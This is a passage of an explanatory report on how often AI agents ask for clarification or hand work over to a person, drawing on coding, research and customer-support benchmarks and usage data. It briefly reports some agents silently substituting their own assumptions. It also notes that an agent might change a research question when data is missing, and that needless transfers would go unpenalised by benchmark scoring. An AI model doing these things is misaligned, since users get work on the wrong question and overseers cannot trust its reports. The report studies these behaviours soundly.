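| C | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| D | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

The difference between a model's ask rates in two domains shows whether it asks for help about equally often in both. Here the difference averages 20 points. When some models ask more in the second domain and others ask less, researchers should average the absolute differences. Otherwise, a 20-point increase in one model and a 20-point decrease in another would cancel out, and the models would appear perfectly consistent.

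Rank correlation measures whether the order carries over. A common version, Spearman's, is

1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks in the two domains. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Models B and C swap places, so Σd² = 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. That sounds high, but four unrelated pairs of ranks would reach 0.8 or more one time in six. With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to pass the usual 5% test of significance.

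The third statistic divides the variation among all eight ask rates into parts. The overall mean is 35%. Coding averages 45% and support 25%, so the domain shifts the rates by ten points up or down. Model A averages 50% and model D 20%, while B and C both average 35%. These averages predict a rate for each cell of the table. For model B in coding, the prediction is 35 + 10 = 45%, five points below the actual rate. What the two averages leave unexplained is the interaction, which captures models reacting differently to the same change of domain. To get the shares, researchers square the deviations and add them up:

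| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 900 | 50% |
| Domain | 800 | 44% |
| Interaction | 100 | 6% |
| Total | 1,800 | 100% |

A large model share means that much of the variation follows the model from one domain to the other. A large domain share means that the models' rates shift together, so their order stays the same. A large interaction share, by contrast, is evidence against a general tendency, because the model's average and the domain's average are not enough to predict the rate. These shares depend on which models and domains a study includes. Adding one model that never asks would raise the model share even if nothing else changed, so shares from different studies are hard to compare.

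All three statistics apply equally to ask rates and to Ask-F1, and the answers may differ. None of them tests transfer.

### How few tasks can hide a consistent tendency

An ask rate from a small test is only an estimate. If a model asks for help on a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 40% ask rate on 30 tasks, it is √(0.4 × 0.6/30), or about 9 points. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 13 points. A model whose true rate is 40% in both coding and support could easily ask on 33% of tasks in one and 50% in the other.

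Noise also affects rank order. Suppose each model in a group has the same true ask rate in both domains, and these rates vary across models with a standard deviation of 10 points around 40%. With 30 tasks per domain, the standard error of each measured rate is about 9 points, nearly as large as the real differences between models. The expected correlation between the two domains' measurements is then about 10² ÷ (10² + 9²), or 0.55, even though the models are perfectly consistent. With 150 tasks per domain, as in HIL-BENCH, the standard error falls to 4 points and the expected correlation rises to about 0.86.

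Repeating the same 30 tasks many times would reduce the noise from a model's randomness, but not the noise from the choice of tasks. Several versions of one task also provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks, and LHAW's 85 office-work variants come from only 13 original tasks. Giving every model the same tasks helps, because if the gaps in those tasks are unusually obvious, all the models' ask rates will tend to rise together and their ranking will change less.

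Even the larger benchmarks can't separate models with similar scores. Liu and colleagues put the uncertainty in a model's paired accuracy at about 5.5 points either way, and warn against treating gaps of a few points as a stable ranking. On the current HiL-Bench leaderboard, the top three models are within four points of one another, but each score has a margin of error of more than four points.

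To estimate how much noise lowers a correlation, researchers can split the coding tasks into two random halves and correlate the models' ask rates across them. Both halves come from the same domain, so any shortfall from a perfect correlation comes from noise. If the halves correlate at only 0.6, a correlation of 0.55 between coding and support, measured on similar numbers of tasks, is little evidence that the models behave differently in the two domains.

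## When coding agents ask

Coding offers unusually good evidence about help-seeking because researchers can compare how agents behave in tests with how they behave for real users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls agents make through the company's public interface for developers. The results from tests and real use seem to conflict. In tests, several models given vague bug reports rarely or never asked about them, while Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, often stops to ask on difficult jobs.

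### Bug reports with the details removed

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 GitHub issues, which are reports of bugs or missing features in real software projects. They came from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark from which human reviewers had already removed issues with too little detail. GPT-4o then rewrote each issue as a short summary that conveyed the general problem but left out what a programmer would need to fix it. For example, one summary mentioned a method that failed on a certain kind of input but didn't name the method. On average, the summaries kept about 18% of the original words.

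The gaps in these summaries are cruder than most real ones. The researchers found that issues that were vague to begin with contained more code snippets, error messages and steps for reproducing the bug than the summaries did. An agent that overlooks the gaps in the summaries would probably overlook subtler ones too.

Six models worked on the issues in three conditions. In the "full" condition, the agent got the complete issue and the developers' comments on it. In the "hidden" condition, it got only the summary. It could not ask questions in either condition. In the "interaction" condition, it got the summary and an instruction to ask the user for the missing details, in at most three exchanges. GPT-4o played the user. It had the complete issue and a list of the files that needed changing, and it told the agent when it didn't have the requested information.

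Answers helped every model significantly, raising the number of issues solved by up to 74%, but no model did as well as it had with the complete issue. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its complete-issue score, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. These percentages overstate what the answers contributed, since an agent that could solve many issues from the summaries alone would also reach a high percentage.

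| Model | Questions per issue | Issues solved after asking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0 | 62% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 6.0 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3.8 | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3.5 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 4.6 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.6 | 5% |

The last column combines the solve rates that the paper gives separately for issues where the model did and didn't learn which files to change. (The paper's discussion puts Sonnet 4 at 41.8% and Qwen at 46%, which doesn't fit those rates.)

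The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek and Qwen asked immediately, including about details that were in the code. Llama asked vague questions, such as whether there were any known workarounds, and learned the least.

### Telling a vague issue from a complete one

In a separate experiment, the researchers gave each agent either the complete issue or the summary and made asking optional. They tested three versions of the instructions: the neutral one told the agent to ask if anything was unclear, the moderate one told it to check carefully for missing details before starting, and the strong one said that its success depended on having all the relevant details. The researchers recorded whether the agent asked anything in its first three turns. The table gives the ask rate on summaries, then on complete issues.

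| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Only Sonnet 4, under every wording, asked about more than half of the summaries and no more than a tenth of the complete issues. Llama asked more often when encouraged, but its strong tendency to ask didn't depend on whether the issue was vague or complete. Qwen never asked by choice. In the interaction condition, it asked only after the researchers added a compulsory step in which it could do nothing else, and it then asked more questions per issue than any other model. So the number of questions a model asks when required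 to is a poor guide to how readily it asks when it has a choice.

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues conclude that models almost never ask questions without explicit prompting. Part of their evidence comes from the hidden condition, where the instructions didn't mention questions and nobody was available to answer them. With the neutral instructions, which are a fairer test of willingness to ask, the six models asked questions about an average of 32% of the summaries.

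The wording also changed which models asked most. DeepSeek had the highest ask rate on summaries under the neutral instructions and the second lowest under the strong ones. Across the six models, the rank correlation between the two sets of ask rates is only 0.26, although the domain, the issues and the harness were the same. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, but any claim about which of them asks most in coding would need to specify the instructions.

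### Which missing facts matter

Asking for missing information helps only if the answer matters and the user knows it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied both conditions in *Asking What Matters*. They derived six categories of missing information from human reviewers' comments on 112 badly specified issues. They then removed information in different combinations of these categories from complete issues, and gave 700 of the resulting versions to an agent that was built on Seed OSS 36B and could not ask questions. Its success rate was 23.7%, compared with 43.8% on the complete issues.

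The researchers estimated how much each category mattered using Shapley values, which average a category's contribution across the possible combinations of available information. The table gives each category's share of the total and its share of the clarifying questions asked by each of two models. CLARITI is a small model that the researchers trained to ask better questions.

| Missing information | Estimated importance | GPT-5's questions | CLARITI's questions |
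|---|---|---|---|
| Error messages and other signs of failure | 34% | 10% | 26% |
| How to implement the change | 18% | 16% | 12% |
| Software versions and settings | 16% | 20% | 16% |
| Steps to reproduce the problem | 14% | 30% | 20% |
| What should happen instead | 11% | 22% | 17% |
| Outside documents | 7% | 2% | 6% |

The confidence intervals overlap, so the researchers treat the ranking only as a trend. It makes sense that error information ranks first, because an error message often names the file and line where the program failed. It is less clear whether users tend to leave out the facts that matter most, because the paper is inconsistent. Its table has error information missing from 65% of the badly specified issues and expected behaviour from 33%, but its discussion swaps the two figures.

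The researchers counted a question as answerable if the complete issue contained the answer and the vague version did not. Only about 37% of GPT-5's questions were answerable. Users could typically answer requests for something they could see or copy, such as "share the stack trace" (the program's record of where it failed), but not questions about the software's inner workings, such as the order in which its components run. Requests for a precise value or a short example also worked better than requests to describe a whole system. Real users may know more or less than they wrote in the issue, so the 37% is only a rough guide.

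When models asked more questions, a smaller share could be answered and success levelled off. On 250 vague issues, the agent solved 22.4% without clarification, 35.6% after GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions, and 36.8% after CLARITI asked 3.0. With the complete issues, it solved 41.6%. CLARITI's success rate was 88% of the rate with complete issues, but its questions closed only 75% of the gap between no clarification and complete issues, while GPT-5's closed 69%. A version of CLARITI trained without the reward for answerable questions asked 2.5 questions per issue and solved 24.4%, only two percentage points more than without clarification. Judging agents only by how few questions they asked would have ranked this version above GPT-5.

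### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic analysed 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, using Claude to classify them. It divided the sessions into turns, each running from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. On more complex goals, Claude asked questions more often and users interrupted more often, but Claude's questions increased faster. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest.

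Anthropic plots the rates in a chart. On the most complex goals, according to a blog post by the software company Cosmic, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and was interrupted in 7.1%. These figures fit Anthropic's summary, reposted by CFA UK, which says Claude asks more than twice as often as it is interrupted on such tasks. They also imply that Claude asked in fewer than 8.2% of turns on the simplest goals, so 16.4% is not typical of the product.

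More experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. But they were also more likely to let Claude act without approving each step. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

The reasons Claude stopped cover much more than the hidden facts in benchmarks:

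| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords, tokens or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the third row closely resembles what *Ambig-SWE* tested. If the same mix of reasons held for the most complex goals, Claude would have stopped to clarify a vague request in about 2% of those turns. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Some of those interruptions may have answered questions that Claude should have asked. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect its behaviour.

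### A much lower rate for the same product

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found far fewer questions than Anthropic did. It collected almost 18,000 coding sessions, mostly with Claude Code, from developers who had chosen to publish their logs. Claude asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the final code the agent had written, which was less often than users interrupted it (3.5% to 5.2%). The researchers call the difference from Anthropic's results surprising.

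Task difficulty explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The *SWE-chat* figures average over all kinds of turns, while the 16.4% covers only the hardest goals. But Anthropic describes the rate on the most complex goals as "more than twice" the rate on the simplest, and it would likely have given a larger multiple if the rate had risen fivefold from 3%.

The users differ too. *SWE-chat* covers 589 early adopters of one logging tool who work on public code, and about 16% of its sessions come from the tool's own developers. Its most common type of user gives precise technical instructions and corrects details, so Claude may have less to ask about. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Claude took an average of about 12 actions per instruction from an expert, compared with five for a novice. Because the amount of work in a turn can differ this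 much, a rate per turn will vary with the user even if the agent's behavior does not.

A difference in definitions may matter most. Baumann and colleagues appear to count only the questions Claude asks through a dedicated tool for structured questions. If so, they would miss questions Claude writes at the end of a reply, as well as many of its requests for test results or passwords. A change in Claude's behaviour over time is a weaker explanation, because the rates in *SWE-chat* stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, and Anthropic's data overlap with the start of that period.

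Rates per turn also look lower than the rates per task that benchmarks report. Anthropic says a typical Claude Code session has about four turns. If Claude asked in 3% of turns, and each turn were independent of the others, it would ask at least once in about 11% of four-turn sessions. If it asked in 16.4% of turns, that share would be about 51%.

Given these differences, the tests and the usage data conflict much less than they first seem to. Every summary in *Ambig-SWE* lacked something important, whereas a real user's message may be complete or may follow several earlier exchanges. Claude Code also gives the model a convenient way to ask, and Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks. When the instructions allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked about most of the vague issues while Qwen 3 Coder never asked, which is a more striking contrast than the one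 between the tests and the usage data.

### Newer models

The models in *Ambig-SWE* date from 2024 and 2025. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, on 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000. Each agent began with an incomplete request and could question a simulated client for as long as it wanted. It then had to build the software without further help. Because the instructions told the agents to clarify important details, the study measures how thoroughly they ask, but not whether they would have asked without being told to.

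The agents stopped asking questions early. When they decided they were ready to build, the client had fully disclosed an average of 33.6% to 53.7% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without talking to the client, 49% after asking its own questions and 75% when it received all the requirements at the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking questions helped both models a lot, but they still completed far fewer tasks than when they had all the requirements from the start.

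When every agent had instructions to ask, the models differed much less than in *Ambig-SWE*. Claude Opus 5 obtained full information on 261 hidden requirements, the most of any model, and GLM-5.3 Flash on 172, the fewest, a ratio of about 1.5. In *Ambig-SWE*, the models' ask rates on vague issues under neutral instructions ranged from zero to 69%. The comparison is loose because the tasks and models were different, but it suggests that models differ more in whether they start asking than in how much they find out once they do.

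When Li, Wang and colleagues let the same two models keep questioning the client while they wrote code, success rates fell from 49% to 26% for Luna and from 39% to 13% for Flash. The researchers suspect that the models confused outdated assumptions with the client's latest answers. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in sessions where a simulated user reveals requirements gradually and criticizes the work. The strongest models' success rates roughly halved in these sessions, and failures were rarely due only to missing information. Agents also introduced bugs and forgot requirements they had already heard.

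Other researchers are trying to reduce needless questions. *CONTRA* (2026) describes agents that ask about things the user has already explained or that have no bearing on the task. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, generates several programs from one request and asks about where their behavior differs, which produces many unnecessary questions. *CONTRA* filters the candidate questions and uses each answer to choose the next one or stop. With agents built on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it balanced relevance and coverage best among the methods compared. By adding such a filter, a developer could substantially change how often an agent asks questions without changing the model.

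### What coding can show about a general disposition

Coding tests show that models given the same tasks and instructions differ in how readily they ask. The tests can't show whether these differences reflect willingness or confidence, because none of the studies measured how confident the agents were before they decided whether to ask. A model that seldom asked may also have known enough to manage without help. In one of the hidden-condition runs, Qwen 3 Coder used its memory of published standards to guess correctly how a program should interpret two-digit years.

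A low ask rate in coding may also reflect the domain. An agent can find many missing facts in the project's files and run the program to test a guess. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. Two models with identical coding results could therefore behave differently when they have no tests. One that relied sensibly on tests when coding might ask far more, while the other might go on guessing.

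How often agents ask varies even within coding. In the *SWE-chat* data, agents stopped to ask in 6.8% of turns when users wanted code written, but in 2.7% when users wanted code explained or tested. A single ask rate for coding therefore couldn't predict both, let alone the rate in customer support.

Coding data alone cannot show whether models rank the same way in other domains, but the *Ambig-SWE* results suggest that a coding test and a support test need at least the same instructions to be comparable. A change of wording was enough to reorder six models on the same issues. HIL-BENCH, with its shared invitation to ask, comes closer to meeting this standard.

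## When research agents ask

A deep research agent plans web searches, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked one such agent about using an inhaled drug to control bleeding after tonsil surgery. Its report scored 83% against a list of what a good answer should cover. When they removed the mention of tonsil surgery from the question, the agent's answer shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell to 42%.

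Nothing in the second run looked like a failure. A coding agent's wrong guess may show up as a failed test, but a report has no such check, and several quite different reports can reasonably answer the same question. The reader may also miss the wrong assumption, especially if they left the relevant detail out of their request because they didn't know it mattered.

Research runs are also long, so an answer can arrive too late to help. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, withheld a detail from agents working with software tools and supplied it partway through. When the missing detail was the goal of the task, agents that learned it a tenth of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts in 78% of cases. Agents that learned it after 70% of the work succeeded in 39%, about the same as those that never learned it (40%). Those tasks took only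 6 to 20 actions. Users in *InterDeepResearch* (2026) complained that deep research tools show too little of their work for anyone to see when to step in, so people watching a longer run may not be able to correct it in time.

### Removing details from research questions

To learn what people leave out of their questions, Wen, Dong and colleagues had three junior researchers use an agent called DR Tulu for two weeks and reword their questions until the answers satisfied them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. Of those 176 first attempts, 45% lacked a limit on scope, such as a time period or population, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as which criteria to compare.

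The researchers then had GPT-5.4 mini remove the same kinds of information from nearly 900 questions in three benchmarks, one kind at a time and then all together. For example, it replaced the name of a fungus species with "a fungus". They checked the rewritten questions by hand. They also applied the method to the junior researchers' final questions, and GPT-4o could tell the results from the real first attempts only 54% to 58% of the time.

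Three agents answered both versions. DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch are fairly small models trained for this kind of work, and the third was GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's search tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored every report against the complete question's requirements. The table compares complete questions with questions stripped of all three kinds of detail. It also gives the share of stripped questions on which the agent asked the user something, stated an assumption and went ahead, or did neither.

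| Benchmark and agent | Score, complete | Score, stripped | Asked | Stated an assumption | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA: DR Tulu | 79% | 29% | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| ResearchQA: GPT-5.4 | 61% | 22% | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| ResearchQA: Tongyi | 84% | 33% | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| ScholarQA-Bench: DR Tulu | 48% | 31% | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
| ScholarQA-Bench: GPT-5.4 | 52% | 38% | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
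| ScholarQA-Bench: Tongyi | 44% | 21% | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| DeepResearch Bench: DR Tulu | 46% | 26% | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| DeepResearch Bench: GPT-5.4 | 39% | 21% | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| DeepResearch Bench: Tongyi | 43% | 26% | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

The falls in score show how much the missing information mattered, but not how badly the agents behaved. The grader used requirements that the agents never saw, so even a careful agent that stated a sensible assumption would have lost points. Removing the scope or the technical terms usually lowered scores more than removing the preferences, and some removals didn't lower them at all. In one case, DR Tulu's score rose from 59% to 84% after "sodium hydroxide" became "a base" and "zeolite" became "a mineral adsorbent", because the agent discussed the original materials anyway.

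The share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them barely changed, from 50% to 51% for DR Tulu and from 71% to 69% for GPT-5.4. Checking the citations would therefore not have shown a reader that the report answered a different question.

With all the details gone, the agents did search differently, jumping between aspects of a topic more often and narrowing their searches less. Fewer of their search terms came from the user's question, and more came from outside the question, earlier searches and any document they had read. The researchers attribute these outside terms to what the model already knew. The agents also found more new documents but didn't draw on them more when choosing what to search for next. They seem to have filled in the missing details with their own expectations.

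GPT-5.4 asked the user far more often than the other two agents, but how often it asked depended heavily on what was missing from the question. It asked 9.5% of the time on two of the three benchmarks when only the technical terms were missing, but at most 1.7% of the time on any benchmark when only the scope was missing. A likely reason is that "a fungus" looks vague, while a question without a time period or a population still reads as complete.

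These ask rates come from a setting that discouraged asking. The system prompt didn't mention that information might be missing, and nobody was there to reply, so an agent that asked ended its run without a report. The published results also don't include ask rates for the complete questions, so we can't tell whether GPT-5.4 asked because something was missing or would have asked anyway.

In most cases, agents stated an assumption more often than they asked. But in three of the four conditions, runs with a stated assumption lost more points than runs in which the agent noticed no gap. Agents may notice only the larger gaps, so this doesn't show that stating an assumption lowers the score.

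### When a user can answer

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) let search agents question a simulated user. Each of its 210 questions describes something obscure using only features that it shares with something famous. One describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a very fast projectile that the other side tries to intercept. The answer is Hornussen, a Swiss game played with a plastic puck, but the description also sounds like baseball. The agent had up to ten rounds, and in each it could search the web, ask the user a yes-or-no question or give its answer. The user replied from a hidden list of distinguishing facts.

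The instructions told agents to identify everything missing and gather evidence on it before answering. Even so, most of the 17 models asked few questions. GPT-5 spent 31% of its rounds on questions, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.25% for GLM-4.5. These are shares of rounds, not tasks, so they can't be compared directly with ask rates. In a smaller test that allowed 20 rounds, GPT-5 asked an average of 1.9 questions per task and Claude Sonnet 4 asked 0.8.

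No model got more than 14% of the questions right, although OpenAI's o3 reached 71.5% when it had all the hidden facts from the start. Part of this gap is by design, because the researchers revised any question that at least two of three test models could answer without asking. The effect of the search tool is more revealing:

| What the agent could do | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
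| Search only | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| Ask only | 25% | 16% | 14% |
| Search and ask | 14% | 7% | 7% |
| Read all the hidden facts | 68% | 59% | 65% |

Seven of the eight models tested in all these ways did better when they could only ask than when they could also search, though for three of them the difference was under three points. The eighth, GPT-4o, did equally well either way. Most likely, models that could search did so instead of asking, even though searching alone could rarely answer the questions they were given.

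An earlier generation of models showed a similar effect in plain question answering. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models ambiguous questions, such as who played Annie, when several actresses have played her on film. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of their replies, and clarifying questions became rarer when the researchers supplied relevant Wikipedia passages. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. However, they also called many clear questions ambiguous, so they were worse at telling the two apart than the paper's title suggests.

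Deng and colleagues also forced agents to ask a minimum number of questions before answering, on a set of 50 tasks. GPT-5's accuracy rose to 40% when it had to ask at least eight, compared with 14% to 20% when it chose how many to ask. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from between 4% and 8% to at most 18%, while GPT-4o-mini's did not improve. GPT-4o-mini already asked questions most often, but it chose them poorly. An agent could also ask several questions without reconsidering its first guess. In one run, an agent asked the user four questions about the Hornussen puzzle, all based on features of hockey, and then answered "Ice Hockey" with 75% confidence.

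In Feng, Huang and colleagues' *IDRBench* (2026), seven models wrote reports on 100 research topics, with and without being able to ask a simulated user questions. The harness paused each model at set points during planning, research and writing, and had it decide whether a question was worth the interruption. A model could ask questions in at most five turns, with only one during planning.

| Model | Asked during planning | Turns used, of 5 | Gain in score | Reports that got worse |
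|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 4.6 | 11.0 points | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 3.4 | 6.4 | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96% | 3.1 | 5.7 | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75% | 2.7 | 5.3 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 1.9 | 5.0 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 81% | 1.3 | 3.4 | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72% | 1.1 | 8.0 | 16% |

Every model asked questions during planning on most topics, and the models differed mainly in how much they asked once research was under way. Asking more did not reliably lead to larger gains. Grok asked least but gained more than every model except Llama. When Feng and colleagues allowed questions at only one stage, on a subset of 30 topics, both models they tested did best when that stage was planning. This supports the approach of *IntentRL* (2026), which trains agents to clarify what the user wants before research begins.

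The size of the gains is less certain. The simulated user answered from a reference report, and the score measured how closely the agent's report matched it, so the answers steered agents towards a higher score. On ten topics, answers from real people raised Gemini's score by 5.5 points, compared with 7.2 for the simulated user. Some reports may also have got worse because of chance differences between two runs rather than because of the answers.

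Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked much less often without these set points. Gulati and colleagues gave three models a tool for asking questions during simulated office work and let them decide when to use it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, GPT-5.2 in 52% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, Claude's first question came on average 50% of the way through, and GPT-5.2's came 43% of the way through. Having to decide whether to ask probably explains much of Claude's fall from 94% to 23%, though the change from writing research reports to office work may explain part of it.

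### Agents that do scientific research

There is much less evidence about agents that run experiments. The most direct comes from *Position* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026), which gave GPT-5-mini ten tasks that each ran from a research idea to a finished report. The model asked one question across all ten tasks when it had a tool for asking and was encouraged to seek feedback, and 92 when it was told to ask before every action. When asking was optional, it tended to make assumptions if an important resource was unavailable.

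The average score fell from 0.39 without the tool to 0.24 with compulsory questions, but this drop doesn't measure the value of asking, because every question received the same automatic instruction to continue. GPT-5-mini was also the model most likely to act rather than escalate in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests, which is consistent with its tendency not to ask here. However, one model and ten tasks are weak evidence for a stable trait.

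In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observed stronger agents over a much longer period. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents handled the engineering but gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers they consulted found serious faults in the drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of rethinking the research. The original papers' authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways.

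When the agents first declared the work finished, they disclosed that their own reviews still recommended rejection and listed what they would do with more time. But the researchers learned of the problem only after the agents had chosen a direction and followed it for days. Kirgis and colleagues recorded every human intervention, including a software fix, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing, but they did not measure whether the agents tried to consult anyone during the work. The project was also a test of independent work, so an agent could reasonably have concluded that it should continue alone.

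An agent must doubt its work before it can raise that doubt with anyone. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an analysis of 800 autonomous research runs, found that agents fail to question whether their approach was sound. When agents do stop for human input, their designers have often chosen the stopping points, so counting the stops would measure the designers' caution rather than the model's. *NORA* (2026), for example, describes an agent for research with geographical data that has such stops built in. The paper warns that without them, the model may switch to another source or even change the research question when a dataset is unavailable.

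No published study seems to measure how often current frontier agents doing scientific research raise a doubt before going ahead, when they are free to choose whether to ask and a knowledgeable person is available.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 appear in both *Ambig-SWE* and InteractComp. Under neutral instructions, Sonnet 4 asked about more of the vague bug reports. Sonnet 3.5 asked more in coding when the instructions pressed agents to check for missing details, and it also asked roughly twice as many questions per search task. GPT-5.4 attempted both the stripped research questions and the software tasks in HIL-BENCH, but only the software tasks came with an invitation to ask, so its results can't separate the effect of the domain from that of the instructions.

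## When customer-support agents hand over to a person

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for support agents built around written policies, such as an airline's rules for changing and cancelling bookings. If a customer has flown the first half of a return trip and asks to cancel the rest, the airline's agent must transfer them to a person. The agent has a tool for cancelling bookings, but the policy forbids using it once the customer has flown any part of the trip. If a customer with a basic economy ticket wants a different flight, the agent must refuse, not transfer. It must also refuse to add a passenger to an existing booking, because even a human agent can't do that.

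In coding and research, the person giving the instructions can usually settle the agent's questions. A customer can supply facts and preferences, but can't approve a refund that the company rules out. The company's staff have that authority, and they may also have information the agent lacks. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of a referral programme's support desk. When they checked human operators' replies against the documents and customer records available to the agent, they could not fully verify about a quarter of the factual claims.

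The policy also leaves the model much less to decide. The models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested differed widely when they could decide for themselves whether to escalate, but they would hand over the same cases if they all understood and obeyed the same clear policy. A high or low hand-over rate in customer support may therefore reflect the policy more than the model's disposition.

Many of a support agent's questions are compulsory too. The retail and airline policies in Barres and colleagues' paper require the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. The airline agent must also ask customers who are booking whether they want travel insurance. If researchers counted these questions as requests for help, an agent that followed the policy would have an ask rate of 100% on tasks that require a change.

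### Retail, airline and telecom

*τ-bench* (2024) and its successor, *τ²-bench*, pair the agent with a simulated customer who gradually reveals a goal. The agent looks up and changes database records while following a policy. *τ-bench* covers a shop and an airline. *τ²-bench* adds a phone company, where the customer also has tools, such as an airplane mode switch on a simulated phone, and the agent has to talk them through the repair. *τ²-bench* has 115 retail tasks, 50 airline tasks and 114 telecom tasks.

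All three policies permit a transfer only if the request is outside the scope of the agent's actions, and all three tell the agent to deny requests that break the rules. They differ in the specific cases they name:

| Domain | Named reasons to hand over | Extra instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | None beyond the general rule | None |
| Airline | Cancelling a trip the customer has partly flown | None |
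| Telecom | A locked SIM card, or a suspended line that the agent may not restore | Try every possible fix first |

An obedient model might therefore transfer customers at three different rates, but we can't tell whether it does from the success rates that most studies report. The τ-bench scorer compares the final state of the database with the one outcome the policy permits, and on some tasks it also checks the agent's replies for required information. If a task calls for a refund, an agent that transfers the customer fails, just as it would for refunding the wrong amount. If the agent should refuse, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that transfers the customer can pass as easily as one that refuses.

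*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench but only 6% of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gives a similar figure for retail, where 5 of the 115 tasks can be passed this way. An agent that immediately transferred every customer to a person would presumably do about as well, because a transfer changes no booking or order. An agent could therefore make needless transfers without lowering its score in more than a third of airline tasks, but in very few retail tasks.

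τ²-bench can also check whether the agent made particular tool calls or met conditions written in plain language, but each task uses only some of these checks. In telecom, success depends entirely on checks of the final state. Barres and colleagues do plot results separately for telecom tasks that the agent can't solve alone and has to transfer. Their overall success rates, such as GPT-4.1's 74% in retail, 56% in airline and 34% in telecom, mix hand-over errors with every other kind.

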